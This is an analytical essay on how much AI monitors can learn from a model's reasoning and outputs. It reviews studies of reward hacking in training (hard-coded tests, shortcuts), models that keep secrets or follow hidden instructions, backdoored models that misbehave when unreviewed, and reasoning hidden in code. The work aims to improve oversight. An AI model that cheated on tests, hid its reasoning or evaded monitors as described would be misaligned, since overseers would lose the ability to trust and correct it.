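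Suppose that after a certain piece of reasoning, the model cheats by hard-coding the test answers 60% of the time and writes a genuine solution otherwise. The reader puts the chance of hard-coding at 45%. It also recognises cheating imperfectly, and would give a hard-coded answer a 90% chance of being a cheat and a genuine solution a 5% chance. Its overall probability of cheating is therefore 0.45 × 0.90 + 0.55 × 0.05 ≈ 43%, so it guesses "honest" and is right 40% of the time, while the ideal reader guesses "cheat" and is right 60% of the time.

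| Reader | Probability given to cheating | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal reader | 60% | 60% |
| Actual reader | 43% | 40% |
| Actual reader with perfect judgement of outputs | 45% | 40% |
| Actual reader with perfect prediction of outputs | 56% | 60% |

The information gap is 0.045 nats and the elicitation error is 0.084 nats. The actual divergence is 0.056 nats, less than half their sum. The divergence allows a shortfall of up to 34 percentage points and the sum allows up to 51, but the true shortfall is 20. Removing the elicitation error, the larger term, leaves the guess unchanged, while removing the information gap eliminates the shortfall. An evaluator therefore cannot rely on the relative size of the terms to decide which to fix first.

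To reduce the information gap, Anwar and colleagues suggest choosing a monitor that better predicts the monitored model, or training the monitor on that model's prompts, reasoning and outputs. To reduce the elicitation error, they suggest a more capable monitor, more computation per judgement and better ways of getting it to apply the intended standard. They expect the elicitation error to dominate at present, because current models have little ability to hide messages in their reasoning. This fits known failures, such as monitors that are distracted by a misleading justification or follow instructions planted in the text.

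If a model writes its reasoning in a private code, the information gap can become the larger problem. Using the model as its own monitor brings the gap to zero, since q and P are the same. Anwar and colleagues cite an experiment by Stickland and Korbak in which the best monitor for a model trained to hide its reasoning was the model itself. For the gap to be zero, the monitor must predict outputs exactly as the model produces them, for example by continuing the reasoning many times and judging each continuation. Asking a copy of the model what the reasoning means may not achieve this. The copy also needs the whole prompt, including any secret instruction that affects the output.

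Anwar and colleagues also show that the information a reader fails to capture equals the average divergence of its odds from the true odds when it has the text, minus the same divergence when it doesn't. In the running example, the classifier that gives odds of 70:30 has a divergence of 0.0326 bits with the text and zero without it. It therefore loses slightly more than the 0.0290 bits the text carries, so its log-loss estimate is negative.

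The split into two errors applies only to properties of the output. Anwar and colleagues are unsure whether their analysis covers properties of the model itself, such as its awareness of being tested.

A limited reader may predict S better from the reasoning than from the output. An ideal reader never would, because S depends on the reasoning only through the output. But a cheat buried in a thousand lines of code may be obvious from one sentence of reasoning, so that I_V(T→S|C) is larger than I_V(O→S|C). If the difference exceeds the sum of the two readers' excess losses, each measured against the best reader in its family, the reader of the reasoning has the lower log-loss. This condition from Anwar and colleagues is stricter than necessary, since the output reader's excess loss only raises that reader's own log-loss.

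### Restricted or unrestricted?

Researchers have disagreed about whether mutual information is the right measure for probing, which trains classifiers on a model's internal states to find out what the model represents. Pimentel and colleagues proposed in 2020 that a probe should estimate mutual information. They noted that, by this measure, a model's representation of a sentence can never carry more information about its grammar than the sentence does. According to Hewitt and colleagues, Pimentel and colleagues concluded that probing is not meaningful. Hewitt and colleagues conclude instead that probes should not measure mutual information. If a program assigned every sentence a unique number, the numbers would carry as much information about grammar as the sentences, but nobody could easily learn grammar from them.

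This reply is convincing for probing, where the aim is to find out what a model has made easy to use. For a hidden variable in published text, the aim may instead be to establish that no reader can recover it. A company that wants to know whether anyone, now or in twenty years, could recover an instruction from its chatbot's replies needs the mutual information, because saved text stays the same while readers improve. If the mutual information is close to zero, no improvement will help them. If it is high, the company must rely on the instruction being hard to compute from the replies. Mutual information doesn't measure that difficulty, since an encrypted message and a plain statement may both carry the full bit.

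Usable information measures only how well the best reader of a certain kind could do. It is the better guide to whether an existing monitor can be made to work, but the result may not hold for another kind of reader. Xu and colleagues tested this with data about people that networks had processed to hide a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender. On three data sets, the processing hid the attribute well from the type of classifier used in training but failed against other types. People and machines can differ too. Frey and Ethayarajh found that the amount of information language models could use in shop listings grew over time, while the amount human readers could use changed little or not at all.

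Enlarging a family can only lower its best loss with the text, so if the family already contains the true odds on S, its usable information can only rise towards the ceiling as it grows. The amount measured depends on which family the evaluator chooses. Some researchers recommend simple families for probing and others recommend complex ones. Hewitt and colleagues decline to name a correct one. They treat the family as a hypothesis about how the information is encoded and advise choosing it for reasons outside the experiment. An evaluator who chose the family after the experiment could report 0 bits for the reply with the 20 synonyms by using logistic regression, or 1 bit by using a program that counts words.

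## How the ceiling and readers' scores respond to change

A score depends on the reader, and usable information depends on the family of readers that the evaluator chose. Mutual information depends on neither, but it is steadier to track across models or over time only while the joint distribution of the hidden variable, the context and the text stays the same. In that case, a new reader, new instructions to the reader or a new grading rule changes the score but not the ceiling. Other changes move the ceiling, some without changing a given reader's score.

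Take a reader of the running example who watches for one marker word, guesses 1 when it is there and guesses 0 when it is not:

| Change | Mutual information | This reader's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.029 bits | 60% |
| The reader swaps its two guesses | 0.029 bits | 40% |
| The grader allows two guesses | 0.029 bits | 100% |
| S = 1 in one conversation out of ten | 0.0105 bits | 60% |
| Ten independent marker words instead of one | 0.247 bits | 60% |
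| The output includes the probability of the marker word | 1 bit | 60% |
| The model always picks the likelier option | 1 bit | 100% |

The swapped guesses still carry 0.029 bits about S, and anybody who knows about the swap can undo it.

### Several readers of the same text

Mason and Anand found a real example of a reader whose guesses are swapped. A supervisor who trusted the confidence their models reported had an AUC of 0.28 to 0.36, while one who reversed the ranking had an AUC of 0.64 to 0.72 from the same reports. The second supervisor has learned how confidence relates to fabrication in these models, which the ideal reader knows by definition.

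An AUC also implies a minimum amount of information. Suppose the second supervisor flags every answer above some level of confidence. Let J be the largest gap, over all possible levels, between the share of fabrications flagged and the share of sound answers flagged. The AUC is the area under the curve that plots the first share against the second. A curve that never rises more than J above the diagonal has an area of at most ½ + J − J²/2, so

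J ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − AUC))

For an AUC of 0.72, J is at least 0.25. If sound answers and fabrications are equally common, the supervisor can then be right at least 62.6% of the time, and by Fano's inequality the reports carry at least 0.046 bits. An AUC of 0.64 guarantees 0.017 bits. (With 200 questions per model, each AUC has a standard error of about 0.04.)

Mason and Anand's impossibility proof assumes that a supervisor observes the same thing whether a claim is sound or fabricated. This assumption did not hold across their data, where even the length of a reply helped to predict fabrication. The theorem still applies to any individual fabrication that meets the assumption. Length may also add little for a reader who sees the question. Mason and Anand balanced the lengths of correct and incorrect replies within each category of question, so the remaining signal probably comes from differences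 between categories, which the reader can already identify from the question.

*Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) examines whether a monitor can tell from a model's written reasoning that a nudge in the prompt influenced the model's answer. The researchers scored the same reasoning with five monitors: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and GPT-5 again with each of two other prompts. The monitors detected between 4% and 23% of cases of what the paper calls implicit influence in one setting, and between 14% and 20% in another.

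The paper also combines the five verdicts, arguing that this would recover any influence that a single monitor had missed. Low detection rates from all five are good evidence against a fault peculiar to one monitor, but weaker evidence that the reasoning contains little information, because five language models may overlook the same clue. Converting a detection rate into bits also requires the false alarm rate. If influenced and uninfluenced cases are equally likely, a monitor that detects 23% of influenced cases and never raises a false alarm extracts 0.126 bits, while one that also flags 23% of uninfluenced cases extracts nothing.

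*Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* (2026) had four monitors flag outputs that seemed to follow a hidden instruction. Any two of them agreed on 82% to 90% of the outputs both had judged. Much of that agreement would occur by chance, because monitors that flag few outputs mostly agree on the rest. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and runs from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.59 and 0.66. Agreement doesn't show that either monitor is right, since both can make the same mistake, but whenever two monitors disagree, one of them is wrong. At 82% agreement, at least one of the pair therefore has an error rate of 9% or more.

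The same study shows how much a grading rule can affect a score. As a control, the researchers compared a monitor's guesses with an instruction that nobody had given the model. The same matches made up 11.7% of the cases where the monitor guessed and 6.7% of all 1,520 cases.

### Internal states and new prompts

A reader's score can also rise because the reader gets something other than the original text, and a ceiling for that text then no longer applies. Cywiński and colleagues compared many methods of giving a reader other material, using their secret-keeping models. They built the Taboo model, whose secret is a word, and the User Gender model, whose secret is the user's gender, from Gemma 2 9B. They built the Side Constraint model, whose secret is an instruction, from Llama 3.3 70B. The auditors that guessed these secrets were smaller models, Gemma 3 4B for the word and the gender and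 Llama 3.1 8B for the instruction. An auditor had one guess at the word or the gender and five at the instruction. GPT-4 rated each of the five for similarity to the true instruction, and the highest rating counted.

With ordinary questions, the auditor saw the prompt and the reply, either alone or with one of four summaries of the model's internal state:

| What the auditor received | Secret word | Secret instruction (similarity) | User's gender |
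|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and reply only | 42.1% | 23.7 | 51.8% |
| Plus tokens from the logit lens | 84.0% | 18.5 | 68.2% |
| Plus tokens with similar embeddings | 85.1% | 48.8 | 55.7% |
| Plus tokens from a sparse autoencoder | 84.7% | 35.0 | 57.6% |
| Plus descriptions from a sparse autoencoder | 62.4% | 19.9 | 85.4% |

The logit lens turns a middle layer's state into a provisional prediction of the next token. The embedding method lists the tokens whose stored vectors are most similar to that state. A sparse autoencoder breaks the state into many features, and the auditor receives either related tokens or a written description of each feature.

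An ideal reader never does worse with more information, but these auditors sometimes did. Adding logit lens output lowered the instruction score from 23.7 to 18.5. As a control, Cywiński and colleagues gave the auditor the same kinds of summaries from the original model, which had no secret word. An ideal reader would have ignored these summaries, but the auditor's success rate on the word fell from 42.1% to between 8.9% and 29.9%. The small auditors also struggled with more than about 50 feature descriptions at once, so the researchers split the auditor's task into several steps for the gender and instruction models.

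*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues that a monitor with access to internal states can beat a reader of the transcript only on questions that the transcript leaves open. This is correct for ideal readers, but Cywiński and colleagues' secret-word experiment is a likely counterexample for limited ones. A reader can often deduce the word from the model's hints, yet three of the four summaries doubled the auditor's success, probably by making information already in the hints easier to use.

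Training also affects how much the internal states reveal. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the Taboo and User Gender models without unrelated conversations. For the Taboo model, this made the methods that read internal states unrealistically effective. They later mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat as secret-related data.

Direct demands for the secret gave the auditor less to work with, since the models usually refused. Here the auditor could also obtain a new reply:

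| Method, with direct demands | Secret word | Secret instruction (similarity) | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and reply only | 1.1% | 13.4 | 50.5% |
| Best summary of internal states | 4.1% | 52.2 | 87.0% |
| New reply with noise in the internal states | 1.4% | 16.8 | 57.1% |
| New reply at a high temperature | 1.6% | 23.0 | 59.8% |
| New reply after many examples of disclosure | 1.5% | 18.0 | 56.1% |
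| New reply with a given opening | 4.3% | 95.9 | 95.5% |
| The model writes the user's next message | 7.2% | 96.8 | 97.7% |

If refusals have the same rate and wording for both genders, they carry no information about gender, and no reader could do much better than 50.5%. When both genders are equally likely, 97.7% accuracy requires at least 0.84 bits of information about gender. The data processing inequality still holds, because the auditor got those bits from new replies to different prompts, not from the refusals. Each prompt has its own distribution over texts.

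Even small differences between prompts can matter. In preliminary tests on the gender model, success rates ranged from 44.6% to 88.0% across ten versions of the given opening. A ceiling calculated for one set of prompts therefore doesn't limit a reader who can write others. For a single new reply, the most revealing prompt available sets that reader's ceiling.

An auditor can also modify the model. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained five models that misbehave only when the prompt implies that nobody reviews their replies. One of them leaves out obvious risks in that situation. Each model had a control without the hidden behaviour. The researchers tried ten prompting techniques, collected 100 replies per technique from each model, and had another model judge them. The judge found the behaviour equally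 often in the trained models and the controls. Because the judge is only one reader, this result doesn't prove that the replies carried no information.

Kane and colleagues then trained a random 5% of each model's parameters on 450 open examples of the behaviour. Models that already had the behaviour learned to show it in every context faster than the controls did. The method also worked on a public model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, whose replies sometimes include false claims that it has run code. For this behaviour, training 5% of the adjustable parameters produced 64% of the effect of training all of them, but it produced none of the effect for two behaviours that a large search had failed to find in the model. The ceiling for the original model's replies does not limit this method, because the auditor reads the replies of an altered model.

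### Sampling, odds, length and exported probabilities

The sampling rule can change the ceiling even when the model and the prompts stay the same. Suppose that in the running example the model chooses between the marker word and one other token. A lower temperature exaggerates its preference:

| Temperature | Probability of the preferred option | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55.1% | 0.007 bits |
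| 1 | 60.0% | 0.029 bits |
| 0.5 | 69.2% | 0.110 bits |
| 0.2 | 88.4% | 0.481 bits |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | 0.875 bits |
| 0 | 100% | 1 bit |

At temperature 0 the model always writes the marker word when S = 1 and never when S = 0, so a reader can tell S from a single output. No reader could recover this bit from a text sampled at temperature 1. It comes from the model's probabilities, which depend on S far more clearly than a single random sample shows.

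A low temperature can also remove information. Suppose the marker word has probability 0.3 when S = 1 and 0.1 when S = 0. At temperature 1, the text carries 0.047 bits about S. At temperature 0, it carries none, because the other token is always more likely and the marker never appears. In Cywiński and colleagues' tests with direct demands, high temperatures raised the auditor's scores slightly. The replies became less coherent and sometimes contained signs of the secret, such as emojis associated with one gender.

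The ceiling changes with the odds of S, but some readers' scores do not. With the original marker word, the mutual information is 0.029 bits at even odds, 0.0105 bits when S = 1 in one conversation out of ten, and 0.0012 bits when S = 1 in one out of a hundred. The AUC is 0.60 in all three cases because it compares one text with S = 1 to one with S = 0, regardless of how common each is. The ideal reader's accuracy rises from 60% to 90% and then 99%, but only because always guessing 0 becomes a better strategy.

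Longer outputs usually carry more information. By the chain rule, a text carries at least as much information as its opening, so cutting a reply short cannot raise the ceiling. This guarantee does not apply when a model is told to write more, because the longer reply may differ from the first sentence onwards and may reveal less.

Exporting extra data along with the text works like lengthening it, in that it can only raise the ceiling. The next-token entropies that Mason and Anand had their models export predicted fabrication better than any feature of the text did. To see what this is worth, they let a supervisor check part of the answers and correct any fabrications found. Without checks, 75.8% of the answers were acceptable. The column for random checks is not theirs but follows from that figure, if every check on a fabrication succeeds:

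| Share of answers checked | Chosen at random | Chosen by length | Chosen by entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78.2% | 79.2% | 81.7% |
| 20% | 80.6% | 82.8% | 86.7% |
| 30% | 83.1% | 87.6% | 90.2% |

Most of the improvement from length at 10% therefore comes from the checks themselves, which bring in outside information about the answers. At 30%, length adds 4.5 points over random checks and entropy adds 7.1.

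A reader with a fixed rule can misuse entropy just as the trusting supervisor misused confidence. Mason and Anand report that the signal reverses for citations, where invented ones have lower entropy than real ones. They are inconsistent about the usual direction, describing fabrications as high in entropy in one caption and low in another. A reader needs to know the direction to set a threshold, but the mutual information is the same either way.

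### Reasoning and outputs during training

Training can change every part of the joint distribution at once. Anwar and colleagues tracked an estimate of mutual information and a monitor's accuracy while training 7-billion-parameter Qwen models in three environments. In each, the model could earn its reward honestly or through a shortcut:

- In coding, the reward depended on two visible tests. A third, hidden test showed whether the program worked in general.
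- In maths, the reward was the same for a correct answer and for any negative number.
- In Lean, a formal language for mathematics, the model translated theorems, and the reward required only that the translation compile, even if it was meaningless.

The monitor was another Qwen model of the same size. It read the prompt and the reasoning, but not the output, and judged whether the model was taking the shortcut. Anwar and colleagues compared a reward for the task alone, a reward for the task and the monitor's approval, and a reward that added the estimated information between reasoning and output. They estimated this information using the lower bound from groups of 16 traces, divided by the length of the output.

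They averaged each series over their training runs and calculated the correlation between the estimate and the monitor's accuracy in moving windows of about 500 training steps. When the reward included the monitor's approval but not the estimate, both quantities deteriorated together, with an average correlation of 0.84 in coding and 0.48 in maths. When the reward also included the estimate, the correlations fell to 0.19 and −0.12. In Lean, the correlations were between −0.13 and 0.08 under all three rewards.

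Anwar and colleagues take the fall in correlation as evidence that the added reward keeps the reasoning informative despite pressure from the monitor. There are at least two other possible explanations. The monitor's accuracy ended high in those runs, so it may have varied too little to correlate strongly with the estimate. The estimate may also have risen in ways unrelated to what the monitor needs, because raising it earned reward. The high correlations are uncertain as well, since two series that both decline over training will correlate whatever the cause.

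The final results suggest one common cause. The last column is the share of outputs that did not use the shortcut:

| Environment and reward | Estimate (nats per token) | Monitor's accuracy | Outputs without the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding: task | 0.002 | 92.5% | 4.3% |
| Coding: task and approval | 0.004 | 28.5% | 28.0% |
| Coding: task, approval and estimate | 0.030 | 88.9% | 88.1% |
| Maths: task | −0.116 | 31.9% | 0.9% |
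| Maths: task and approval | −0.160 | 6.4% | 3.1% |
| Maths: task, approval and estimate | 0.069 | 94.3% | 98.7% |
| Lean: task | 0.019 | 16.0% | 14.9% |
| Lean: task and approval | 0.023 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Lean: task, approval and estimate | 0.059 | 51.2% | 74.3% |

If accuracy and the last column use the same definition of a shortcut, a monitor that always answers "no shortcut" without reading anything would have an accuracy equal to the last column. In coding, it would score 28.0% without the estimate in the reward and 88.1% with it. The real monitor scored 28.5% and 88.9%. Its improvement therefore doesn't show that the reasoning became more revealing, because a model that takes the shortcut less often would produce the same rise. Separate accuracies for honest and dishonest outputs would show whether it did.

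In coding with the task reward alone, the opposite happened: the monitor was right 92.5% of the time while the estimate was almost zero. About 96% of the outputs used the shortcut, so always answering "shortcut" would have been slightly more accurate than the monitor.

The added reward had a practical benefit, whatever the reasoning revealed. Compared with training on the monitor's approval alone, it reduced use of the shortcut from 72% to 12% in coding, from 97% to 1% in maths and from 98% to 26% in Lean.

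Even a perfect estimate of this quantity would only give an upper limit on what a monitor can learn about the shortcut, because the reasoning may mostly reveal other things about the output. This probably happened in Lean. After training with the estimate in the reward, 53% of the reasoning traces contained the complete final translation word for word. None of the traces from a model trained on the true objective did, and that model's estimate was a third as high. Copying makes the output easy to predict, but when Anwar and colleagues deleted the copied passages, the monitor's accuracy barely changed, from 51.2% to 51.6%. They attribute the copying to drafting, because the model often wrote a candidate translation in its reasoning and sometimes revised it.

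Anwar and colleagues prove that if training keeps the old reasoning and only adds to it, raising the estimated quantity cannot reduce what an ideal monitor learns about a property. By the chain rule, the longer reasoning carries at least as much information about the property as the old reasoning did. Actual training may replace the old reasoning, and it also changes the outputs and how often they have the property. When Anwar and colleagues repeated the Lean experiment with Gemma-4-12B, the estimate rose from 0.036 to 0.060 over training with all three rewards, while the monitor's accuracy fell from 65% to 51%.

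### A stable quantity with an unstable estimate

Mutual information cannot be negative, so the estimates of −0.116 and −0.160 in the maths environment cannot be its true values. The method should not give a negative average either. For a given output and its 16 traces, correct scores give the probability that each trace led to that output. The average log-ratio is then the divergence of those probabilities from equal probabilities, which is never negative, and dividing by the length of the output does not change its sign. Chance is unlikely to explain the negative estimates, because the standard deviation between runs was only 0.02. It is more likely that the scores differ from the probabilities used in sampling.

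The estimate may therefore change with the software, the sample size or the number of comparison values, while the mutual information stays the same. For channel A, increasing only the number of comparison values raised the lower bound from 0.40 to 1.59 bits.

The ceiling can also rise while the estimate barely changes. Suppose a model always prints a secret of 8 random binary digits, and an update lengthens the secret to 20 digits. The mutual information rises from 8 bits to 20. With 16 comparison values, the estimate rises only from 3.94 to 4.00 bits, and most evaluators would conclude that nothing had changed.

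Evaluators can separate some of these causes if they keep the old texts and the old model. They can rerun the estimate on the old texts with the new software or settings to see how much of a change comes from the estimator. They can also draw fresh samples from the old model, with the old prompts and sampling rule, to see how much comes from chance. Any difference that remains between the old and new models under identical settings could still reflect bias, since the bias of most estimators depends on the distribution they measure.
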